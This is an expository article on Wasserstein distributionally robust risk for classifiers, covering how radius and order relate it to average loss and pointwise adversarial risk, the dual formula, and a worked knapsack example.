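# Wasserstein distributionally robust risk between average loss and pointwise worst-case loss

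## Average loss, worst-case loss and distances between distributions

The Wasserstein robust risk of a machine-learning model is its highest expected loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. The distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The risk belongs to distributionally robust optimization, a field between statistics and operations research that looks for decisions that perform well when the exact data distribution is unknown. In machine learning, it measures how badly a trained classifier could do on data somewhat different from its test data. Researchers often present it as a scale from the ordinary test loss to the loss when an adversary alters every input in the most harmful way.

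### The two familiar losses

Take a classifier that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture x is a grid of 28 by 28 grey levels between 0 and 1, so 784 numbers, and it comes with a label y, the digit that the writer meant. A loss function ℓ(x, y) scores the classifier's answer on one picture. If P stands for the distribution of pictures and labels, the average loss, or standard risk, is

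$$R(P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(x,y)\big].$$

The true distribution is unknown, so P is usually the empirical distribution of a data set, which gives each of its n pictures the weight 1/n, and the expectation becomes an ordinary mean. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its mean is the error rate. For example, a classifier that gets 150 of 10,000 test pictures wrong has an average zero-one loss of 1.5%. Because the zero-one loss has no useful gradient for training, engineers train with a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy.

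Neural networks can have a low error rate and still fail when someone changes the input slightly. The usual way to measure this fixes a bound ε and lets an adversary move every picture, separately, to the worst position within that bound. The result is the pointwise adversarial risk:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\varepsilon}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big].$$

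The supremum inside the expectation is the highest loss at any position x′ within ε of a given picture, and the expectation averages these worst-case losses over all pictures. With zero-one loss, a picture counts as an error if any position within ε of it is misclassified. For example, a correctly classified "7" whose nearest misclassified position is 0.3 away counts as correct at ε = 0.2 and as an error at ε = 0.4.

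Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) show in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that even one of these inner searches for the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units. In practice, attacks only approximate the worst perturbation.

Each image here has its own perturbation budget ε, and any unused part cannot be transferred to another image. In their 2017 workshop paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka call this opponent a pointwise adversary and contrast it with one that perturbs the whole data set jointly under a single budget. They consider the joint adversary because some examples are easier to attack than others, and it can concentrate on those. Defining such a budget exactly requires a distance between whole data sets, or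 more generally between distributions.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance starts from the notion of a coupling. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution π over pairs (z, z′) in which z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, give the standard picture: the two distributions are piles of sand, and a coupling is a set of instructions for reshaping one pile into the other, with π recording how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Many plans will do the job. The distance of order p, for finite p ≥ 1, is the cost of the cheapest one, when moving a unit of mass over a distance d costs d^p:

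$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The p-th root brings the result back to the units of ordinary distance.

As a small example, suppose each data point is a single number. P puts probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 10, and Q puts 1/2 on each of 1 and 13. One plan sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, with moves of length 1 and 3. A crossed plan sends 0 to 13 and 10 to 1, with moves of length 13 and 9. Other plans blend these two by splitting the mass at each point. The first plan is optimal at every order. At order 1 the distance is the mean move length, (1 + 3)/2 = 2. At order 2 it is the root mean square, √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24.

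The distance of order ∞ replaces the average by the longest move in the plan:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\|z-z'\|,$$

where "ess sup" is the largest distance once one ignores moves of probability zero. In the example it equals 3. That the numbers climb from 2 through 2.24 to 3 is no accident. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove that W_p never falls when p rises, and that it tends to W_∞. Raising a distance to a high power makes long moves dominate the average, until the amount of mass that travels stops mattering and the length of the longest trip is all that counts. Suppose 99% of the mass stays where it is and 1% moves by 3. Then the order-1 distance is only 0.03 and the order-2 distance 0.3, while the order-∞ distance is still 3.

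### Fixed labels, the ground norm and the order

In classification a data point z is a pair (x, y), and a plan that could relabel pictures for free would be of little use: the adversary would leave the picture of a 7 alone and declare it a 2. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with a cost of the form

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

The transport cost is c_x for moving a picture and infinite for changing its label, so no plan with a finite total cost changes any labels. Every distribution at a finite distance from P therefore has the same proportions of 0s, 1s and so on as P, and the resulting risk does not measure the effect of a change in how common each digit is. A moved picture also keeps its old label however far it moves. If the move turns a 7 into a recognisable 2, a classifier that answers "2" is still counted as wrong.

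The definition leaves two more choices open, and papers sometimes use the same letter for both.

The ground norm measures how much a single picture has changed. The maximum norm gives the largest change in any pixel, and the Euclidean norm gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. For example, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both.

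The order p controls how unevenly the movement may be spread across the pictures in the data set. Staib and Jegelka distinguish the order from the ground norm by writing q for the norm. They express the joint constraint as a mixed norm, taking the q-norm of each picture's displacement and then the p-norm of the resulting list. Sinha and colleagues use p for the ground norm and fix the order at 2 in their typical cost, the squared norm. They also omit the square root, so a radius of 0.01 in their notation corresponds to 0.1 in the definition above.

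### The ball and the robust risk

All distributions within distance ρ of the reference distribution P form the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ and order p. The Wasserstein robust risk is the highest expected loss in that ball:

$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=\sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big].$$

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) calls the Wasserstein distributionally robust risk the "robust risk". For zero-one loss, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses its title as the name for this risk, and one minus that error is the Wasserstein robust accuracy.

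For finite p, the condition that Q lies in the ball amounts to a transport budget: the mean of (distance moved)^p over all the data may not exceed ρ^p. How the adversary spends it is open. Pictures that the classifier already gets wrong can stay where they are, which leaves more movement for the rest. If a share m of the pictures all move the same distance and the others do not move, the movers can each go as far as ρ/m^(1/p). With ρ = 0.1 this gives:

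| Share of pictures that move | Farthest move, order 1 | Farthest move, order 2 | Farthest move, order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the lower left entry, a move of 10 under the Euclidean norm is the same as turning 100 pixels from black to white, which can erase a digit. Two pictures on this grid are at most 28 apart, so with a radius of 0.1 the adversary can replace one picture in 280 with any other picture at order 1, but only one in 78,400 at order 2, which makes a radius hard to interpret without its order.

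Within the ball, the adversary can move each of the n pictures as a whole to one new place, or split a picture's weight, leaving part of it at the original position and sending the rest elsewhere. Staib and Jegelka, simplifying a result of Gao and Kleywegt, show that when the loss has a bounded slope, an adversary who moves only whole pictures falls short of the full robust risk by at most a term that shrinks like 1/n, so splitting matters little for large data sets.

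### Why transport

Another family of distances, the f-divergences, averages some function of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Around a finite test set, a ball built from the usual f-divergences contains only reweighted versions of the set, in which some pictures count for more and others for less but no new pictures appear. Sinha and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein ball does include distributions that put probability on unseen points, and a slightly perturbed picture is such a point.

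Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, consider samples from a distribution with a density. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the samples must give each of them positive probability, but the true distribution gives any single point zero probability, so the ball contains it with probability 0. A Wasserstein ball can contain both discrete and continuous distributions, and with a suitable radius it contains the true one with high confidence.

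Reweighting distances also don't depend on how near two points are. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) illustrates this with histograms of grey levels from 0 to 255, comparing a nominal histogram with the true one and with that of an image too dark to show much detail. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true histogram and 2.33 for the dark image, so any ball large enough to contain the true histogram also contains the dark image's. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true histogram, at 30.7 against 84.0 for the dark image, because shifting pixels by a few grey levels adds much less to it than shifting them by a hundred.

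The distribution in that example is the histogram of one picture. The phrase "Wasserstein attack" sometimes refers to something similar. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes an attack that moves pixel mass within a single image. This is a pointwise attack that uses an unusual distance, and it has no budget shared among images.

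### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of transport goes back to Monge in 1781 and Kantorovich in 1942 (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Worst cases over distributions entered operations research separately, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace them to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, which is one reason later researchers turned to balls around a reference distribution. Pflug and Wozabal were the first to define these balls with a transport distance, in a 2007 paper on investment portfolios.

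The motive was mostly statistical. A decision chosen because it looks best on a sample will, on average, look better on that sample than it really is, an effect known to decision analysts as the optimizer's curse. One remedy is to guard against every distribution near the sample, but for years the only general methods of computing the worst case were slow and not guaranteed to find it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses of practical interest the problem reduces to a finite convex program. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allowed reference distributions other than a sample. One of their applications is the probability that an insurer goes bankrupt when a convenient random process stands in for its true reserves. Gao and Kleywegt independently released a very similar result a few days later. All three papers center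 on a dual formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number, the penalty on movement.

In 2017, Sinha and colleagues and, in parallel, Staib and Jegelka applied the idea to neural networks and connected it to adversarial examples. Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty for moving probability mass during training and accept whatever radius results, while Staib and Jegelka fix the radius and divide it among the training examples.

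This early work already contains two versions of a scale. Blanchet and Murthy write that their radius "interpolates" between no uncertainty about the distribution, at zero, and a great deal of it. Staib and Jegelka instead fix the radius and raise the order to ∞, where the robust risk equals the pointwise adversarial risk at ε = ρ. The popular account of one scale from average loss to pointwise worst-case loss conflates the two. It leaves open whether increasing the radius at a fixed order ever leads to the pointwise risk, what changing the order does at a fixed radius, and what a bound on the robust risk, computed on one data set, guarantees for new data.

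## What is proved about the two ends of the scale

Saying that the Wasserstein robust risk interpolates between average loss and pointwise worst-case loss makes three claims. The risk starts at the average loss when the radius ρ is zero, ends at the pointwise adversarial risk as ρ grows, and in between passes through every value that the pointwise risk takes. Theorems settle all three, and the second is false for every finite order p.

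### The start at the average loss

If W_p(P, Q) = 0, some transport plan moves no mass, so Q = P. The ball of radius zero therefore contains only the reference distribution, and the robust risk is the average loss for every order p. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that their convex program then returns the expected loss on the sample. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that adversarial accuracy at radius zero is the ordinary test accuracy.

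A scale should also approach its starting value smoothly. It does so when the loss has a bounded slope, meaning that moving an input by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld for some constant L. A plan within the budget moves mass by at most ρ on average, whatever the order, because W_1 never exceeds W_p. The mean loss can then rise by at most Lρ:

$$R(P)\ \le\ R_{\rho,p}(P)\ \le\ R(P)+L\rho.$$

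The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so its slope is unbounded. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 test pictures wrong, and 5 others lie exactly on its boundary, where a tie-breaking rule gives them the right label. The average loss is 2%. At any positive radius, the adversary can push those 5 over the boundary by moving them a tiny distance, so the robust risk is at least 2.5%.

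The other 975 pictures cause no such jump. If each is at least 0.1 from an error, turning a share m of the data into errors by moving these pictures uses at least m · 0.1^p of the budget ρ^p, so m is at most (ρ/0.1)^p. At order 2, that is 1% of the data for ρ = 0.01 and 0.01% for ρ = 0.001. So as the radius shrinks to zero, the zero-one risk tends to the error rate with boundary points counted as errors. This limit equals the average loss if ties already count as errors or if the boundary has probability zero, and real data hardly ever lie exactly on a boundary.

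### Order ∞ gives the pointwise risk exactly

Staib and Jegelka prove in Proposition 3.1 that the robust risk of order ∞ and radius ρ equals the pointwise adversarial risk at ε = ρ. They prove the two inequalities separately.

For the lower bound, let T(x, y) be the position within ρ of x where the loss for label y is highest. Move every input to its own worst position and call the resulting distribution Q̂. No input has moved farther than ρ, so Q̂ lies in the ball of order ∞, and

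$$R_{\rho,\infty}(P)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat Q}[\ell(x',y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(T(x,y),y)\big]=R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\rho}(P).$$

If no single position has the highest loss, one uses positions that come as close to the supremum as desired.

For the upper bound, take any distribution Q in the ball. W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ρ holds exactly when some coupling π moves no mass farther than ρ, apart from events of probability zero. Under this coupling, the new position x′ is always one of the positions that the pointwise adversary could have chosen, so

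$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x',y)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(x',y)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sup_{\|u-x\|\le\rho}\ell(u,y)\Big]=R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\rho}(P).$$

The last step holds because the supremum depends only on the original pair (x, y), which follows P. Since the bound holds for every Q in the ball, it holds for the highest average loss over the ball. Splitting an input's weight between several positions doesn't help the adversary, because the average of several losses is never above the largest of them.

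Staib and Jegelka cover this second half in one sentence. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, write it out for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. They use a sequence of nearly optimal couplings and assume that some subsequence of the displacements converges almost surely. A bounded sequence of random variables need not have such a subsequence, but the assumption is unnecessary if the proof starts from a coupling that already respects the bound, as above. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves the same equality for an adversary who may choose each new position at random.

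The same structure appears in operations research as sample robust optimization, which surrounds each data point with its own set of possible values. *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) explains the connection by noting that a Wasserstein constraint of order ∞ bounds every displacement separately.

### When the equality is well defined

The proof assumes that the pointwise risk exists. This risk is the expectation of a supremum over uncountably many positions, and such a supremum can be too irregular to have an expectation. Pydi and Jog (2022) argue in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that ignoring this problem has led to incorrect proofs in the theoretical literature.

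Pydi and Jog begin with two classes and zero-one loss. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1. The adversary can cause an error on an input of class 0 exactly when it lies within ε of some point of A. The risk therefore depends on the probability of the set of all points that meet this condition, called the enlargement of A. Probability theory usually works with Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countably many operations. Pydi and Jog show that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set A whose enlargement is not Borel.

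One quick repair is to use all inputs whose distance from A is at most ε. That set is always closed, but it gives the adversary slightly too much. If A is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε is at distance ε from A, yet no point of A is within ε of it. The two versions agree when the data of both classes have probability densities. Pydi and Jog's main repair keeps the original definition and extends probabilities to a somewhat larger family of sets, the universal completion. Their results give these conditions for the equality:

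| Loss and input space | What Pydi and Jog prove |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss, Borel set A, any complete separable metric space | Equality holds, and a fixed rule that sends each input to one new position attains the risk |
| Zero-one loss, Lebesgue-measurable set A, ordinary d-dimensional space | Equality holds, and some distribution in the ball attains the risk, though the proof supplies no such rule |
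| General loss, upper semi-analytic in the input (a weaker condition than Borel measurability) | Equality holds |
| General loss, upper semicontinuous in the input | Equality holds, and a fixed rule attains the risk |

A loss is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along inputs approaching that point. A network built from continuous layers has a continuous loss, which meets this condition, and it divides its inputs into Borel sets. The equality therefore needs no extra assumption for the networks that engineers train.

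Pydi and Jog let the adversary perturb each class within its own ball of radius ε. At order ∞ this is the same as one ball with an infinite cost for changing labels, because the radius limits how far each input can move. At finite order the two differ, because an adversary with a single budget can use most of it on one class.

### Finite order makes the adversary stronger

At a finite order p and the same radius ρ, the robust risk is at least the pointwise risk. The pointwise adversary moves each input by at most ρ, so the mean of (distance moved)^p is at most ρ^p. Every such attack therefore produces a distribution inside the ball of order p, and the robust risk is the highest loss in that ball. The inequality between the two risks appears in Staib and Jegelka's Proposition 3.1 and holds for every order from 1 to ∞.

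The finite orders fall into sequence too. Since W_p never falls when p rises, a distribution within ρ at a high order is also within ρ at every lower order. The balls grow as p falls, and so does the highest loss inside them:

$$R_{\rho,1}(P)\ \ge\ R_{\rho,2}(P)\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ R_{\rho,\infty}(P)=R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\rho}(P)\ \ge\ R(P).$$

The gaps can be wide. Suppose that a classifier gets every input right and every input is exactly 0.2 from an error. At ε = 0.1 the pointwise adversary achieves nothing. With ρ = 0.1, the distributional adversary can leave part of the weight in place and move the rest by 0.2, and the share that can move is (0.1/0.2)^p:

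| Order p | Robust zero-one risk at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| ∞ | 0% |

A finite-order attacker has more attacks available than a pointwise one because it can divide its budget unevenly across inputs, and for this reason Bai and colleagues call the finite-order threat strictly stronger. The two risks can still be equal. If the loss rises at the same constant rate L from every input and never levels off, moving some inputs farther than others raises the average loss no more than moving them all equally, and every order gives R(P) + Lρ.

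By the inequality, a certificate for the finite-order risk at radius ρ also certifies the pointwise risk at ε = ρ. The converse fails, because the classifier in the table has zero pointwise risk at 0.1 but half of its answers can be wrong at order 1.

The table also shows the risk falling to the pointwise value as p rises. This holds in general for zero-one loss. Moving an input to an error at distance r > ρ uses r^p of the transport budget ρ^p, so the share of such inputs that the budget covers is at most (ρ/r)^p, and this bound tends to zero as p rises. Staib and Jegelka saw a similar tendency in networks they trained at increasing p.

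Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe the limit using the transport cost (d/ε)^p. As p grows, this cost tends to 0 for moves shorter than ε and to infinity for longer ones, which matches the pointwise rule. For a move of exactly ε, the cost stays at 1, whereas under the pointwise rule it is 0.

Moves of exactly ε can greatly change the risk, as one of their examples shows. Three classes of equal weight sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and distance is the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates. With ε = 1, the pointwise adversary can move all three classes to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest achievable risk is 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by any amount, the adversary can no longer make it meet either of the others. The first two classes can still meet, and the lowest achievable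 risk drops to 1/3. Because of this jump, Kim and Kwon replaced the pointwise rule with smoother costs, such as (d/ε)^p with p above 1, when they studied how training on a sample carries over to the whole population.

### Where a growing radius leads

At a fixed finite order, the risk does not stop at the pointwise value as ρ increases. It has already reached or passed the pointwise risk at ε by the time ρ = ε, and from there it can only stay level or rise. In the limit the adversary can afford to send every input anywhere, subject only to the rule that labels stay fixed:

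$$\lim_{\rho\to\infty}R_{\rho,p}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\ell(x',y)\Big],$$

where x′ ranges over the whole input space. Since two digit pictures are at most 28 apart under the Euclidean norm, the risk for them reaches this limit by ρ = 28 at the latest. Any classifier that gives at least two different answers somewhere in the input space, even a flawless one, then has an error rate of 100%. A classifier that always answers "7" is the exception: its error rate is the share of pictures that are not 7s, at every radius.

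The risk often reaches its maximum much sooner. In the example where every input is 0.2 from an error, the risk is 100% for all ρ ≥ 0.2, at every order. In general, the risk reaches its maximum once the budget is at least the average transport cost of moving each input to the nearest point where the loss is highest. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) defines a critical radius from the smallest value of this average cost over all the models under consideration.

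Part of the confusion may come from the word "robust". In operations research, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain, robust optimization protects a decision against the worst value in a whole set of possible values, however likely each one is. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) calls this worst case the robust optimization limit of the Wasserstein problem as the radius grows. In machine learning, "worst case" usually means the worst position within ε of a given input. Saying that the Wasserstein risk runs from the average case to the worst case is therefore correct in the operations research sense but misleading in the machine learning sense.

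The limit can also change which decision is best. The same paper constructs a one-dimensional problem in which the decisions at the two ends of the permitted range are equally good on average, but the robust limit selects a single decision strictly between them. At suitable finite radii, the solutions of order 1 and order 2 tend to cluster near different ends, with similar average performance on new data but different extreme losses. The problem was designed to show this effect, so it proves that the order can matter but doesn't show how often it does.

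As the radius grows, the finite-order risk passes through every value of the pointwise risk wherever the finite-order risk is finite, with one exception caused by boundary points. If one distribution uses a budget b₁ and another b₂, an even mixture of them uses at most the average of b₁ and b₂ and has the average of their losses. The robust risk is therefore a concave function of the budget ρ^p, and a finite concave function has no jumps at positive budgets. For zero-one loss it can jump at zero because of boundary points, which the pointwise risk at any positive ε also counts. If there is no jump, or if the pointwise risk at ε is higher than the level just after the jump, the two risks agree at some radius no larger than ε. This radius depends on the classifier and the data, so it cannot be worked out from ε alone. The exception is when the pointwise risk equals the level just after a jump.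 In the example of 1,000 pictures with 5 on the boundary, the pointwise risk at ε = 0.05 is 2.5%. The finite-order risk is 2% at radius zero and above 2.5% at every positive radius, because the adversary can always get a little of the weight of the other 975 pictures misclassified. It approaches 2.5% as the radius shrinks but never equals it.

### Losses that grow too fast

When the input space is unbounded, the finite-order risk can be infinite at every positive radius. Put all the reference probability at the number 0, let the loss be the square of the input, and set p = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The adversary moves a share 0.1/t of the mass a distance t, which uses the budget exactly:

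| Distance moved | Share of mass that moves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The expected loss is 0.1t, and t can be arbitrarily large. For a general order p, the share is (ρ/t)^p and the expected loss is ρ^p · t^(2−p), which grows without bound when p is below 2 and cannot exceed ρ² when p is 2 or more. For this reason, Stefansson and colleagues exclude orders below 2 from their study of regression with squared loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats as standard the result that the risk is infinite when the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance.

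If the loss grows too fast for the order, the risk also doesn't approach the average loss as ρ shrinks to 0. With squared loss at order 1, the risk is the finite average loss at ρ = 0 and infinite at every ρ > 0. For a loss that grows exponentially, the risk is infinite at every finite order, but at order ∞ it is the pointwise risk and can be finite. This problem mostly doesn't arise for image classifiers, because pixel values are bounded, zero-one loss never exceeds 1, and the cross-entropy of a ReLU network grows at most in proportion to the distance the input moves.

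Even a finite risk may have no worst-case distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single reference point, in which a sequence of two-point distributions approaches the worst-case risk but no distribution attains it. The loss max(0, x − 1) with the reference at 0 and p = 1 behaves this way. Moving a share ρ/t of the probability to a distant point t yields an expected loss of ρ(1 − 1/t), which approaches ρ as t grows but never equals it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a worst-case distribution to exist, which also depend on how fast the loss grows.

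### Radius and order as separate parameters

The robust risk has two parameters, which have different limits. The table is for a bounded loss and omits ties at a boundary or at a distance of exactly ρ.

| Parameter that changes | Parameter held fixed | Limit of the robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radius falls to 0 | Any order | Average loss |
| Radius grows without limit | Any order | Worst loss anywhere in the input space, label by label |
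| Order rises to ∞ | Radius ρ | Pointwise adversarial risk at ε = ρ |

At a fixed radius ρ, the risk at every order is at least the pointwise risk, so changing the order alone never gives the average loss. At order ∞, raising the radius from 0 to ε takes the risk from the average loss to the pointwise risk at ε, but every value in between is also an ordinary pointwise risk. The distributional definition therefore adds something new only at finite orders.

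## The worst-case error rate as a transport budget: duality and a worked example

At a finite order, computing the robust risk from its definition requires a search over infinitely many distributions. The dual formula avoids this search. With zero-one loss, the formula is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution gives the radius at which the robust error rate equals a given pointwise error rate.

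### The dual formula

For every radius ρ > 0 and every finite order p,

$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big\}\Big]\Big\},$$

where x′ ranges over the whole input space and the label y stays fixed.

The number λ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. An adversary with no budget limit would move each input x to the position x′ where the loss minus the penalty λ‖x′ − x‖^p is highest. The expectation in the formula is the average of these highest values, and λρ^p is the penalty for using the whole original budget. If λ is too low, the adversary's average transport cost exceeds ρ^p, and if it is too high, some of the budget stays unused. At the minimizing λ, the average transport cost fits the budget.

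Because the penalty λ replaces the shared transport budget, the best position for each input can be found separately. For a data set of n pictures, each trial value of λ requires n separate searches instead of one joint search over all n pictures.

The formula also shows why squared loss has infinite risk at order 1. If the reference distribution puts all its mass at 0, moving mass a distance t adds t² to the loss and incurs a penalty of λt. The difference, t² − λt, has no upper bound for any λ.

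### Why the formula is exact

Blanchet and Murthy give a short proof that the right-hand side is never too small. Take any transport plan π that stays within the budget, and any λ ≥ 0. The unspent budget, ρ^p minus the expected transport cost, cannot be negative, so adding λ times the unspent budget can only increase the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(x',y)]\ \le\ \lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big]\ \le\ \lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{u}\big\{\ell(u,y)-\lambda\|u-x\|^p\big\}\Big].$$

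This holds for every plan and every λ, so any λ gives a certificate, meaning a proved upper bound on the robust risk. A poorly chosen λ only makes the bound looser.

We still need to show that some dual multiplier makes the bound exact. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) does this by treating the robust risk as a function L(b) of the budget b = ρ^p. L(b) never decreases as b grows, and it is concave by the mixing argument given earlier.

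At any positive budget b, a concave function has a line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of that line. Then L(b′) ≤ L(b) + λ(b′ − b) for every other budget b′, which rearranges to

$$L(b)=\lambda b+\max_{b'\ge 0}\big\{L(b')-\lambda b'\big\}.$$

The maximum on the right is the largest value of expected loss minus λ times the transport cost that an adversary can achieve with no limit on transport. Without a limit, the adversary can choose the best position for each input separately, so the maximum equals the expectation in the dual formula. If L is infinite at one positive budget, it is infinite at every positive budget, and both sides of the formula are infinite.

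The step from choosing the best plan to choosing each input's best position swaps a supremum and an expectation. Zhang and colleagues call the condition for this swap the interchangeability principle, and prove that the dual formula holds at all positive radii if and only if the principle holds at all positive values of the dual variable. The swap raises the same measurability questions as the pointwise risk, but continuous losses cause no difficulty. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn required piecewise concave losses, and Blanchet and Murthy required the loss and the cost to be semicontinuous. Zhang and colleagues also allow infinite transport costs, which covers the rule against changing labels.

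The formula can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues point out that its right-hand side is continuous there, so when boundary points make the risk jump at 0, the formula gives the limit of the risk as ρ decreases to 0 instead of its value at 0.

The dual variable λ is also the slope of L, the rate at which the risk rises per unit of extra budget. Because L is concave, λ never increases as the budget grows. It reaches zero once the budget is large enough for the adversary to move every input to its position of highest loss. While λ is positive, any worst-case plan uses the whole budget.

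### Zero-one loss as a knapsack problem

Write d for an input's distance to error, and count a tie on the decision boundary as an error. At price λ, the adversary has only two sensible choices for a correctly classified input. Leaving it in place earns 0, and moving it to the nearest error earns 1 − λd^p. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has d = 0 and earns 1 without moving. The dual formula becomes

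$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda d^p)\big]\Big\}.$$

The formula now depends on the classifier only through the distribution of d. Two classifiers whose distances to error have the same distribution therefore have the same robust error rate at every radius and order, even if they are wrong on completely different inputs. For λ > 0, the adversary moves an input if d is below the cutoff λ^(−1/p) and leaves it alone if d is above it.

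Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use this formula to turn the attack on a finite data set into a familiar packing problem. Suppose there are n equally weighted inputs, and let v_i be the weight of input i that ends up misclassified. The adversary solves

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,d_i^{\,p}\le\rho^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1n.$$

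This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods and may take part of an item. Here every unit of misclassified weight has the same value, so the adversary starts with the inputs that are already misclassified, which use none of the budget, and then moves the others in order of increasing distance to error until the budget runs out. No other order does better, because if a plan moved weight from a distant input while a nearer one still had unmoved weight, moving the nearer weight instead would produce the same amount of error with less of the budget.

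The budget may run out partway through an input, so that only part of that input's weight moves. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* describes the same greedy procedure and proves more generally that, for any loss that has a worst-case distribution, n data points have one with at most n + 1 positions, in which at most one data point splits.

### Ten points worked in full

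Take ten equally weighted points whose distances to error are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The classifier gets one of them wrong, so the average loss is 10%. Each point has weight 0.1, so moving a point at distance d costs 0.1 · d at order 1 and 0.1 · d² at order 2. Adding these costs from the nearest point outwards gives the budget needed for each error rate:

| Distance of the point | Error rate once it fails | Budget needed, order 1 | Budget needed, order 2 |
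|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 90% | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 100% | 3.2 | 16.0 |

With a radius of 2, the adversary at order ∞ can move each point by at most 2, so the five points with distances up to 2 fail and the error rate is 50%.

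At order 2 the budget is 2² = 4. Moving the first seven points uses 3.5 of it. The next point is at distance 5, so moving all of its weight would use 0.1 × 5² = 2.5. Only 0.5 is left, which is enough to move a fifth of that weight, so the worst-case error rate is 0.7 + 0.1/5 = 0.72.

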